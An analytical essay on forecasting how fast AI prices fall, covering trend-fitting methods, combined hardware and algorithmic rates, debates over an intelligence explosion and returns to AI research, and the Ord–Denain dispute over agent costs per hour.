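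The table adds the corrections. The rows with autocorrelation are rough, because Farmer and Lafond's formula is less accurate for such short series.

| Method | 80% range for the fall | Chance of at least a thousandfold fall | Chance that the price rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 12 to 1,300 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Student's *t* | 6 to 2,500 | 17% | 4% |
| Student's *t*, *θ* = 0.25 | 4 to 3,700 | 19% | 5% |
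| Student's *t*, *θ* = 0.63 | 3 to 5,000 | 21% | 6% |

The last column shows a poor fit between the model and some AI price series. Epoch AI's series includes only new lows, so it can't rise. A forecaster with such a series should either switch to the lowest price currently on offer, which can rise when a seller withdraws a model, or choose a distribution of shocks that only lowers the price.

The central forecast is also a median, which can mislead someone setting a budget. If a job costs $1,000 today, the median forecast for its cost in three years is $8. Under the normal distribution, the average is about $43, because the few outcomes in which the price stays high raise it.

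Collecting prices more often over the same period doesn't improve the estimate of the drift, which depends only on the first and last prices. If the forecaster splits the same four years into 16 quarters and the shocks are independent, each quarterly shock has a standard deviation of 0.4. The forecast is now 12 quarters ahead, so its variance is 0.16 × (12 + 144/16), which is again 3.36. Quarterly data do give a better estimate of *K*, which narrows the Student range to between 11-fold and 1,500-fold. Sixteen years of data would narrow it further, to between 17-fold and 950-fold, and most of the remaining spread would come from future shocks.

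Extending the same forecast to ten years gives a central estimate of about a 10 million-fold fall. Even under the normal distribution, the 80% range runs from 23,000-fold to 4 billion-fold. Four years of data this volatile can barely support a ten-year forecast, and the formula doesn't allow for a lasting change in the trend.

### Combining hardware and algorithmic trends

Another approach is to forecast each cause of the price fall separately and add the rates in log points, which is the same as multiplying the yearly factors. This works only if each rate covers a different part of the fall. Gundlach and colleagues' 5.3-fold yearly price fall, for example, already includes cheaper hardware. Multiplying it by their hardware trend of 1.43-fold a year would give 7.6-fold a year and overestimate the total fall after ten years by a factor of 36.

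*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates of algorithmic progress into a central rate of 0.92 log points a year, or 2.5-fold, with a range of 0.42 to 2.02. The main estimate, 1.17 from Gundlach and colleagues, excludes hardware, and the other three come from training. Hardware can therefore be added separately. Adding 0.34 log points a year for it raises the central rate to 1.26, which means prices fall 3.5-fold a year, or about 44-fold in three years.

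The sum should be close to the price trend measured directly, and the forecaster has to explain any gap. On GPQA Diamond, the directly measured trend is 1.67 log points a year, 0.41 higher than the sum. Tadepalli's lower algorithmic rate accounts for 0.25 of the gap, competition for 0.14 and a slightly slower hardware trend for 0.02. The forecaster then has to decide whether competition will keep lowering prices and whether to include the training estimates in the average.

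The error range depends on whether the two trends tend to be wrong in the same direction:

> variance of the sum = *σ*ₕ² + *σ*ₐ² + 2*ρσ*ₕ*σ*ₐ

Here *σ*ₕ and *σ*ₐ are the standard deviations of the hardware and algorithmic forecasts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Suppose these standard deviations are 0.3 and 1.2 log points over three years. The algorithmic figure roughly matches Tadepalli's range and, like that range, leaves out future shocks. With no correlation, the 80% range around 44-fold is 9-fold to about 210-fold. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 7-fold to about 260-fold. Multiplying the two optimistic ends together, and then the two pessimistic ends, amounts to assuming a perfect correlation and gives 6-fold to 300-fold. The correlation has little effect here because algorithms account for 94% of the variance when the errors are independent. Better evidence about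 the algorithmic rate would narrow the range much more than better evidence about hardware.

Two papers give reasons to expect a positive correlation in future. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on computing growth could also slow algorithmic progress, because developers need large training runs to discover some improvements and to benefit from them. Ho and colleagues discuss a similar possibility in an appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. If better methods increase the capability gained from each extra unit of computation, developers with larger budgets benefit more. Ho and colleagues leave measuring this effect to future work.

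Errors in past estimates can be negatively correlated. Gundlach and colleagues get their algorithmic rate by dividing the hardware trend out of the combined trend, so if their hardware estimate is too low by some factor, their algorithmic estimate is too high by the same factor, and the product of the two stays the same. Treating these two errors as independent would make the combined trend look less certain than it is.

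A Monte Carlo simulation can handle such links more easily than a formula. The forecaster draws a random value for every uncertain input, calculates the result and repeats this many times. Tadepalli does so 200,000 times to study whether AI research could keep accelerating through better software alone. The inputs are independent, but two of the calculated ratios share a denominator, the growth rate of research staff, so a low draw for that rate raises both. Likewise, a cost forecast should draw the hardware trend once per run and use that value both when subtracting the trend from past prices and when estimating the split. If the hardware trend may change in future, that change needs its own draw.

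### Common errors

An unusual price at either end of the series distorts the forecast. If the first price in a series of four yearly changes was twice its normal level, Farmer and Lafond's method overstates the yearly fall by 0.17 log points and the three-year fall by a factor of 1.7. An unusually low last price causes a larger error because the forecast also starts from it. If that price is half its normal level, the forecast price after three years is too low by a factor of 3.4.

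GPT-3's $60 price is a risky starting point because few companies then sold anything comparable. Sources also date it differently. Du dates the price to June 2020, while Appenzeller counts from late 2021. A thousandfold fall by late 2024 is tenfold a year if counted from late 2021, but less than fivefold a year if counted from June 2020. To detect this kind of error, a forecaster can refit the trend without the first price, then without the last, and see how much the rate changes.

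Mixing rates from different periods is harder to notice. A hardware trend from 2006–2021 and an algorithmic trend from 2023–2025 may both be correct, yet their sum needn't match the price fall in either period. Recalculating all the rates over the same dates exposes the problem. Rates fitted to short periods can also have opposite signs, as in Zhu's three indices of the price per completed task. The two that rise start in April and September 2025, while the one that falls starts in March 2026. The indices also use different estimation windows, and none shows a clear trend, so the difference in sign isn't evidence that prices began to fall.

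A forecast score above 100% is the clearest sign that a benchmark has been extrapolated past saturation. A model family that scores 85% and gains 10 points a year would pass 100% within two years. The transformed score that Gundlach and colleagues use keeps forecasts below 100%, but it makes results near the top sensitive to small changes in score. On a test of 100 questions, going from 97 to 98 correct answers changes the transformed score about as much as going from 50 to 60. If *b*₁, the coefficient that links score to price, is 1.5, that one extra answer changes the estimated price by a factor of 1.9.

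A price series for an easy score also stops showing what that score costs once the cheapest model that reaches it is much better than the target. The price of GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond at first fell at a rate of 133-fold per year. Extending that trend from May to mid-December 2024 would have given a forecast of less than one cent per million tokens, but the cheapest model that reached the score, Phi 4, cost 12 cents and scored well above GPT-4's level. When this happens, the forecaster should switch to a harder score.

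## Why the same data support opposite judgements about very large improvements

A forecaster who extends a trend past the data has to judge whether it will last, and informed people judge this very differently. One example is the claim that a given AI capability will become a thousand or a million times cheaper. The price of matching GPT-3's score on MMLU has already fallen a thousandfold, so both sides accept that falls of that size happen. They disagree about whether the prices of other capabilities will fall as much, and whether any price can fall a millionfold.

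### The cases for and against

The optimistic case starts from the 5- to 13-fold yearly price falls that researchers have measured since 2023. At those rates, a price falls a thousandfold in about three to four years and a millionfold in five to nine. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, get similar timescales from the effective compute used in AI development, which has grown roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, it grows a thousandfold in three years and a millionfold in six. Part of that growth comes from larger budgets, so it overstates the saving for a fixed capability. But Davidson and Houlden think software alone could produce gains of this size once AI systems do the research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, estimates that an automated researcher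 would do about 50 times as much work each week as a human, because it would think faster and never stop.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, disagrees. AI already helps to improve AI, but he estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion also summarises, find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. Byrnes attributes much of the past saving to changes that developers can make only once.

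Both camps accept that costs fell steeply while research spending rose steeply. They disagree about what would happen to costs if spending stopped rising.

### Two curves through the same points

Suppose the price of a capability has fallen fivefold a year. One forecaster expects this to continue, and another expects an S-shaped curve, in which the total improvement levels off at a ceiling *K*:

> improvement after *t* years = *K* ÷ (1 + (*K* − 1) × 5^(−*t*))

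On this curve, the rate of improvement is the original rate multiplied by one minus the fraction of the ceiling already reached, so it stays within 10% of the original rate until the improvement passes a tenth of the ceiling. The table uses a ceiling of 10,000-fold.

| Years | Exponential | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5-fold | 5-fold |
| 2 | 25-fold | 25-fold |
| 3 | 125-fold | 123-fold |
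| 4 | 625-fold | 588-fold |
| 6 | 16,000-fold | 6,100-fold |
| 10 | 10 million-fold | 10,000-fold |

After four years the forecasts differ by only 6%, far less than the usual scatter in AI prices. Suppose the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.3 log points and every measurement so far falls exactly on the exponential. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under the exponential divided by their probability under the S-shaped curve, is then only 1.02. Someone who started 70% confident in the exponential should now be 70.4% confident, and someone who started at 10% should be at 10.2%.

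Two more years of data on the exponential would raise the likelihood ratio to about 210 and bring even the second person to 96% confidence in the exponential. But that person could reasonably have expected a ceiling of a billion, in which case the two curves would be hard to tell apart until about year 11. The test is weaker still if shocks are permanent. If prices follow Farmer and Lafond's random walk with yearly shocks of 0.8 log points, all six years of data favour the exponential by only 1.5 to 1.

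The same ambiguity appears in real prices. In Emberson and Roodman's data, the yearly price fall for a newly reached performance level slows from 75-fold to 4.7-fold within two years. If that rate, measured in log points, keeps shrinking by the same proportion each year, the total fall approaches about 4,500-fold and never reaches a millionfold. If the rate instead settles at 4.7-fold, a millionfold fall takes about seven and a half years. Under both assumptions the price falls a thousandfold in about three years, so for a capability that has only just appeared, they disagree mainly about the next thousandfold fall.

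### Which technologies AI resembles

When the data don't show which curve is right, the forecast depends on the forecaster's starting view, which usually comes from other technologies. Computing and DNA sequencing both make very large improvements seem more plausible. Nordhaus traced a long decline in the cost of computing, and a cost that halves every two years falls about 34 billion-fold in 70 years. The price of DNA sequencing fell about two million-fold from 2001 to 2025.

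The costs of most products have fallen far more slowly. Even solar modules, a famous success, would take 57 years to get a thousand times cheaper at the yearly rate Lafond and colleagues measured. Of the 66 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's dataset, 13 showed no statistically significant fall in cost.

AI prices don't fit either group well. Computing hardware prices took decades to fall as far as they did, and no technology in Farmer and Lafond's data had prices that fell at anything near fivefold a year. A sceptic can therefore expect AI prices to return to ordinary rates of decline. An optimist can reply that the comparison omits software, which developers can change and distribute without building factories. I think the record supports the sceptic on how long such a rate lasts, since no price in that data kept falling fivefold a year for a decade. It gives less reason to doubt a very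 large total fall, because the costs of computing and sequencing both fell more than a millionfold.

Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, instead compares AI with electrification and computer-controlled machines, citing studies in which productivity rose quickly after a business adopted the technology and then stopped rising. Those studies describe the benefits to adopters. They don't show that the technology itself stopped getting cheaper, so they are weak evidence for a limit on how far prices can fall.

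### Whether developers can repeat past gains

Some of the best-known savings have limits. Quantisation, the move to number formats with fewer bits, can go little further once models run at 4 bits. A mixture-of-experts model that uses a tenth of its parameters for each token needs about a tenth of the computation, but the provider must still store the whole model in memory. Using a hundredth would save more computation but leave even more parameters idle.

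Distillation is harder to classify. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of its larger teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training computation. That is a more than thirtyfold reduction, but it leaves out the computation used to train BERT. Model size matters more for forecasting prices, and DistilBERT had 40% fewer parameters than BERT, which makes it only about 1.7 times cheaper to run.

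A long forecast depends heavily on how much of the past gains came from such changes. At 5.3-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found on GPQA Diamond, a price falls about 150-fold in three years. Suppose quantisation supplied fourfold of this and mixture-of-experts designs fivefold, and neither gain can be repeated. The remaining 7.4-fold is equivalent to 1.95-fold a year. Over ten years, the price would fall about 17 million-fold at the original rate and 800-fold at the reduced rate.

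One reply is that every improvement happens only once, including each generation of chips, and that trends continue because new improvements replace old ones. This reply is good if there are many improvements of moderate size, but weaker if a few large ones produced most of the gain. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. His best guess is that software improvements cut the computation needed to train a model to a given capability about tenfold a year (80% interval 2 to 50), which would make DeepSeek-V3's methods nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. He finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. He thinks better data probably explains much of the difference, along with a few methods whose benefit grows with scale.

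Developers can repeat some savings only while their training budgets keep growing fast. Tadepalli cites an estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson that developers can cut the computation needed to run a model about tenfold by spending 10 to 100 times as much on training. Distillation and training small models for longer both make this trade.

### How much room is left

A thousandfold saving is possible only if current systems waste at least that much. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate the waste by comparing AI training with human learning. They put a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ FLOP and guess that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, a gap of 5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They add 4 to 12 more because people spend little of their lives studying, often from poor material, and because evolution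 is unlikely to have found the best learning algorithm. The midpoint of the total is 13 orders of magnitude.

This calculation is rough, as Davidson and colleagues say. It treats a FLOP in a computer as equal to one in a brain, and it extrapolates the size of GPT-6's training run from earlier models. If that run used 10²⁷ FLOP instead, the first gap would shrink from five orders of magnitude to three. Eight of the estimate's 13 orders come from a judgement about how much better than a brain a learner could be. Still, even if the estimate were a million times too high, it would leave room for a further ten-millionfold improvement.

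There may be much less room to cut the cost of reaching a fixed, modest score. A model with one billion parameters can already beat GPT-3 on MMLU. Shrinking it enough to cut its computation per token another thousandfold would leave a million parameters, which take up half a megabyte at 4 bits each. A model about the size of one novel in plain text would then have to answer exam questions in dozens of subjects. A large model that uses very few parameters for each token, or looks facts up, could avoid this problem, and cheaper hardware would also account for part of the fall in cost. But a millionfold fall is much easier to imagine for a capability that now takes an enormous model than for one that already runs on a phone.

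The brain's low energy use is the most intuitive argument that AI could still get much cheaper. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so an hour of expert thought uses 0.02 kilowatt-hours, which costs a fifth of a cent at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If the same work costs $20 with an AI system, that is 10,000 times the cost of the brain's energy.

One objection is that the brain's efficiency shows that physics permits thought using little energy, but not that engineers can achieve this in silicon. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the energy limits of computation, adds that hardware may not be able to become much more efficient than the brain. If the brain falls six orders of magnitude short of the practical limits, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching it, but if the brain is already near those limits, matching it would use up most of the possible improvement.

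Critics of this second argument point out that it concerns hardware, whereas a better algorithm does the same work with fewer operations, however much energy each takes. Even for hardware, a brain near the physical limits would cast doubt only on forecasts of capabilities beyond the brain's. Existing AI capabilities could still become cheaper wherever computers use more energy than people do.

Estimates of how much improvement is still possible don't show how fast developers will achieve it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that returns to research must eventually fall too low to sustain acceleration, because AI will run into physical and computational limits. If 13 orders of magnitude of improvement remain, returns could fall that low long after a millionfold improvement, but if only three remain, they would do so before AI improved that much.

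### Whether research effort can keep growing

AI companies have improved efficiency while hiring at great speed, so the past rate may depend on hiring that cannot last. Tadepalli measures this dependence in a model of AI research. He compares the 0.92 log points a year from his four pooled efficiency estimates (range 0.42 to 2.02) with growth in research labour, which he puts at 0.86 from staff numbers at leading AI companies. The ratio is the return to research:

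> returns = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research labour = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of all the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient (2 to the power 1.07). The exponent is the returns to research, and its 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs.

Suppose first that AI adds nothing to research. If staff numbers kept growing at 0.86 log points a year for ten years, efficiency would rise about 10,000-fold, but the companies would need 5,400 times as many people. If staff numbers stayed constant, ten years of work would multiply the total research done by 9.6 and efficiency by only 11. Both cases assume the same returns to research, so the whole difference comes from hiring.

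AI systems that do research could replace that growth because companies can copy them. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* contrasts the thousands of people who now work on frontier AI research with the equivalent of millions that automation could add. If doubling the total research done so far makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, the same chips can run 2.1 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, so they finish it slightly sooner than the last. With returns below 1, efficiency less than doubles each time, so each doubling of research takes longer than the last and progress slows.

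The table shows this calculation for different returns, assuming that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, researchers never duplicate each other's work, the returns stay constant, and the first doubling takes a year.

| Returns | Efficiency gain per doubling of research | Years to a thousandfold gain | Years to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.7-fold | 31 | 206 |
| 1.0 | 2-fold | 10 | 20 |
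| 1.07 | 2.1-fold | 7.7 | 12.6 |
| 1.5 | 2.8-fold | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Returns of 0.8 and 1.5 are both well inside Tadepalli's interval, so two people who accept his data can disagree about whether a millionfold gain will take about three years or about two centuries.

His model also requires AI to take over research tasks quickly enough, since the tasks that only people can do would otherwise hold up the rest. He measures this with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human-only work. After he removes the part of the trend that came from more computation, the returns for automation are 3.45, again with 1 as the dividing line.

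In Tadepalli's Monte Carlo simulation, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws, which in his model means that progress accelerates without more chips or people. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of acceleration, because it depends on input ranges that he chose to span the published evidence. In another 37% of draws, only the efficiency returns failed to exceed 1. The rate of efficiency progress is how fast the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance falls, excluding savings from cheaper hardware. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

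### Testing Tadepalli's inputs

The four efficiency estimates are 1.17 log points a year from the prices of open-weight models, 0.99 from training language models, 0.92 from training image-recognition models, and 0.09 from the part of language-model progress that doesn't depend on scale. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the first estimate and a sixth to each of the others. The table shows how the efficiency returns change under other defensible choices.

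| Choice | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|
| Tadepalli's baseline | 1.07 |
| Use only the estimate from model prices | 1.36 |
| Weight all four estimates equally | 0.92 |
| Use only the three training estimates | 0.78 |
| Count computation for experiments as a research input | 0.80 |
| Use staff growth across the whole sector, about 23% a year | 4.4 |

The weights matter because the baseline is so close to 1. The price estimate deserves extra weight because it is the only one that measures the cost of running models, but giving it half the total weight is a judgement. The last row mostly shows how much the result depends on whose staff are counted. Progress at the frontier probably comes more from the leading companies than from the average employer in the sector.

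His pooling method averages the sources' uncertainty but leaves out their disagreement, so the 0.09 estimate lies far outside the range of 0.42 to 2.02. This has little effect on how often the efficiency returns exceed 1. If each draw instead came from the range of a single source, picked at random with the same weights, the returns would exceed 1 in about 57% of draws by a rough calculation, compared with his 56%. The individual ranges may still be too narrow. Epoch AI's essay gives an updated interval of 1.5- to 64-fold a year for the language-model estimate, much wider than the one in the pool.

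The periods don't match either, as Tadepalli acknowledges. The staff growth figures date mostly from late 2022, while two of the training estimates go back to 2012. Dividing one growth rate by the other also assumes that staff numbers had been growing steadily. If hiring sped up recently, the total research done has grown more slowly than staff numbers, and the calculation understates the returns.

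Considering computation, by contrast, gives reasons to lower the estimates. The model doesn't separately account for the chips that researchers use to run experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of them would slow AI researchers down. Davidson, who is generally sympathetic to the possibility of acceleration, gives a related reason to lower estimates of returns. Researchers may have found easy improvements each time larger computers became available, which they couldn't do with a fixed stock of computers. He notes that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months when measured at a fixed level of performance, compared with every nine months in Epoch AI's estimate. Including the slower figure in the pooled estimate lowers the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.99.

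The estimate for research tasks looks safer at 3.45, but the 60% figure behind it comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. The returns fall to about 1.4 if we include tasks longer than one hour, and also if we instead assume that no amount of extra work on one research task can make up for a lack of work on another. With both changes, they fall to about 0.5.

Tadepalli's paper appeared in late October 2026 and seems not to have drawn a published reply yet. Other estimates of the same threshold vary about as much as his inputs do. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, and their estimates run from 1 to 4. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, put the chance of this at roughly even. They rely on evidence that doubling research effort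 more than doubled efficiency in several kinds of software, all much narrower than general AI research. A study of computer chess put the returns at 0.83.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, address the question using Epoch AI's index of model capability. Progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Even if AI had already made researchers four times as productive, a figure they think is probably too high, the gain would be only 9% per point. On that estimate, the feedback is about 60% as strong as it needs to be, a much smaller shortfall than Naam's.

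In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho sees evidence for and against very large improvements. His tenfold rate for software progress would raise the usual estimates of returns severalfold, but those estimates also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. He leans towards thinking that limits on computation would prevent runaway acceleration, but still gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year.

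### Evidence from inside Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published a study of whether AI has already begun to speed up research at Anthropic, based on 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. METR gave little weight to employees' own estimates that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast.

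Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the causes would give competitors a road map, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

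Readers of the study drew opposite conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson lists other possible explanations for the data, including a one-time jump, developers optimising for the metrics, and a shift of computation towards reinforcement learning.

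Even a real doubling of speed wouldn't show whether progress would keep accelerating. If AI suddenly did as much research as all of Anthropic's staff, progress would at first run twice as fast, whatever the returns. With returns of 0.8, it would then slow down again unless research effort kept growing, but with returns of 1.5 it would keep accelerating. METR's result also concerns the ability of Anthropic's best models, not the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability, so it provides little evidence about the efficiency returns that Tadepalli found most likely to fall short.

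## A worked disagreement: are longer AI tasks getting more expensive?

AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools, can complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. It is less clear whether their work is getting cheaper compared with hiring a person. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, thinks the best agents are probably becoming more expensive for each hour of human work they replace. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI and researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have argued against this view.

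### How METR measures the length of tasks

To find a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, staff at METR first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They then fit a logistic curve to each agent's results, which has roughly this form:

> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *H*)^*b*)

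Here *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the time horizon, and *b* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *H* is two hours and *b* is 0.7, the agent completes 73% of half-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks. The agent may need only minutes for any of these tasks.

The human times are least certain for the longest tasks. For its revised task set, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. If agents' costs follow difficulty, their cost per human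 hour could fall as time horizons grow from two minutes to 30 and rise after that, even with no change in efficiency.

METR's headline figures also leave out cost, because its staff let each agent keep spending until more spending stops helping.

### Ord's cost per hour

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), proposes a simple way to include cost:

> hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's time horizon ÷ length of the time horizon

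If both the horizon and the cost per task triple each year, the hourly cost stays the same. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, growing 6.9-fold a year, so the cost per task could have risen just as fast without making agents any less competitive with people.

We can't tell from METR's total bills whether longer tasks are getting more expensive, because METR sometimes spent far more than an agent needed to reach its best performance. Ord instead used a METR chart that plots the time horizon each model reaches against the money spent on a task. On each model's curve, he marked the "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and the "saturation point", where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

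At their sweet spots, the models cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. Longer tasks cost much more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost $240 instead of about $10. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

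Those figures are for one attempt, and a model fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon. METR describes a measure that corrects for this by dividing the cost of an attempt by the chance of success. By that measure, o3's work cost $700 an hour, assuming the buyer can recognise failures and each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt.

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points on the curve. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He acknowledges that the chart covers only a few models, and that he didn't plot hourly cost against release date or estimate any trend numerically. He was also puzzled by how expensive OpenAI's models looked, and suspected that METR had estimated their prices from those of an older model. If o3's true costs were a quarter of those shown, it would have cost $88 an hour at its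 full horizon, less than the engineer.

Hourly cost at the saturation point can also mislead, because it can rise when newer models add an expensive option, even if the work older models could do costs no more than before. Suppose model A completes one-hour tasks for $5 and gains nothing from further spending. Model B also completes one-hour tasks for $5, but can complete two-hour tasks for $200. B is at least as good as A at every budget, yet its hourly cost at saturation is $100 and A's is $5. The sweet spot is a fairer comparison, and the evidence for rising costs is weaker there. Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 both cost 40 cents an hour at their sweet spots, although Grok 4 is newer and has a much longer horizon.

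### Paying for reinforcement learning at every use

Ord expects costs to keep rising because of how developers train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts problems, and the training process reinforces whatever led to correct answers. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord separates two effects. RL makes a model better at a given length of reasoning, and it lets the model make good use of much longer reasoning. In one early example, the reasoning became about 30 times as long, and the extra length contributed most of the gain. Ord estimates that RL made up about 1% of the cost of training those first reasoning models. A developer can spread that cost over all its customers, but the 30-fold increase in tokens recurs every time someone uses the model at that level.

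Ord then compares how much the two kinds of computation raise scores, using charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in computation at the time of use raised the score on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the RL line is about half as steep, he concludes that RL has to grow 10,000-fold to match a hundredfold increase in computation at the time of use. That figure is rounded, since at 33 points per hundredfold increase in RL, a 60-point gain would need about a 4,300-fold increase. A later chart for o3, in which 10,000 times as much RL raised the score from 26% to 88%, fits the 10,000-fold figure better.

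Scaling up RL added little to the total cost of training while RL was a tiny part of it. Once a developer spends as much on RL as on pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text), another tenfold increase in RL raises the whole training bill 5.5-fold, from two units to eleven. In October 2025, Ord thought the leading companies were not far from that point. Further gains would then have to come mainly from longer reasoning, which would raise users' bills.

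Some critics expected token use to rise only once, with later gains coming from more RL. Ord replies that more RL wouldn't avoid rising costs per use, because most of its benefit comes from the longer reasoning it makes possible. But in one of his own comparisons, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match its scores on software engineering and GPQA Diamond. A buyer who was satisfied with o3's scores can therefore get them from GPT-5 with roughly a third of the tokens. Only buyers who want the new best score have to pay for longer reasoning.

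### Denain's reply

Denain replied to Ord for Epoch AI in February 2026. He agrees that spending more on running a model often improves results more than additional RL does, and that the first models to solve a harder task can be expensive to run. He disagrees about how long the high cost lasts. Every model in Ord's chart was among the best available when it came out, so the chart can't show how the cost of a capability changes afterwards.

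Denain's example is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same share. The newer model cost more per token, but the total cost still fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Denain estimates very roughly that the cost of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, in line with the lower part of the range supported by studies of fixed-performance prices. At 10-fold a year, a job that cost $50,000 when an AI could first do it would cost $500 two years later.

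He also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the computation axis of the o1 chart, and Ord had few points to read the slopes from. In a study of RL at much smaller scales, one training method improved more than twice as steeply with computation as another. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of training costs.

Denain thinks the price decline could slow. Very small models may never become good general agents, and distilled models tend to be brittle in ways that benchmarks miss. FrontierMath is also a weak guide to long agent tasks, because solving a math problem with one checkable answer is unlike doing a week of software development.

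His argument leaves much of Ord's intact, because Ord also expects prices to come down after a wait. The length of the wait is:

> wait in years = ln(first hourly cost ÷ affordable hourly cost) ÷ ln(yearly fall)

Suppose o3's work cost $350 an hour at first and becomes worth buying when its price falls to the engineer's $120 an hour. That takes eight months if prices fall fivefold a year and under six months if they fall tenfold, so the high initial price is hardly a persistent burden.

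But suppose the first hourly cost doubles each year, as it might if Ord is right. With prices falling fivefold a year, the wait grows by ln 2 ÷ ln 5, or 0.43 years, each year. If the longest horizon on offer doubles every three months, the longest affordable horizon doubles only every 4.3 months and falls further behind. If the first hourly cost stays flat, the wait stays the same and both horizons grow at the same speed. A faster price decline shortens the wait, but whether the wait grows depends on the trend in hourly cost at the frontier, which Denain did not measure.

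### Redwood's comparison with human costs

Redwood Research's analysis addresses that trend by expressing an agent's cost as a share of what a person would cost for the same task. An example with invented figures, in which a person costs $120 an hour, illustrates why this is useful.

| Case | Length of task | Human cost | Agent's cost | Agent's share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 1 hour | $120 | $6 | 5% |
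| Next year, if cost grows with length | 8 hours | $960 | $48 | 5% |
| Next year, if cost grows faster | 8 hours | $960 | $480 | 50% |

The cost per task rises at least eightfold in both scenarios for next year. If the agent's cost stays at 5% of the person's, agents would still be cheaper after another advance of the same kind. If it rises to 50%, another such advance would make the agent five times as expensive as the person.

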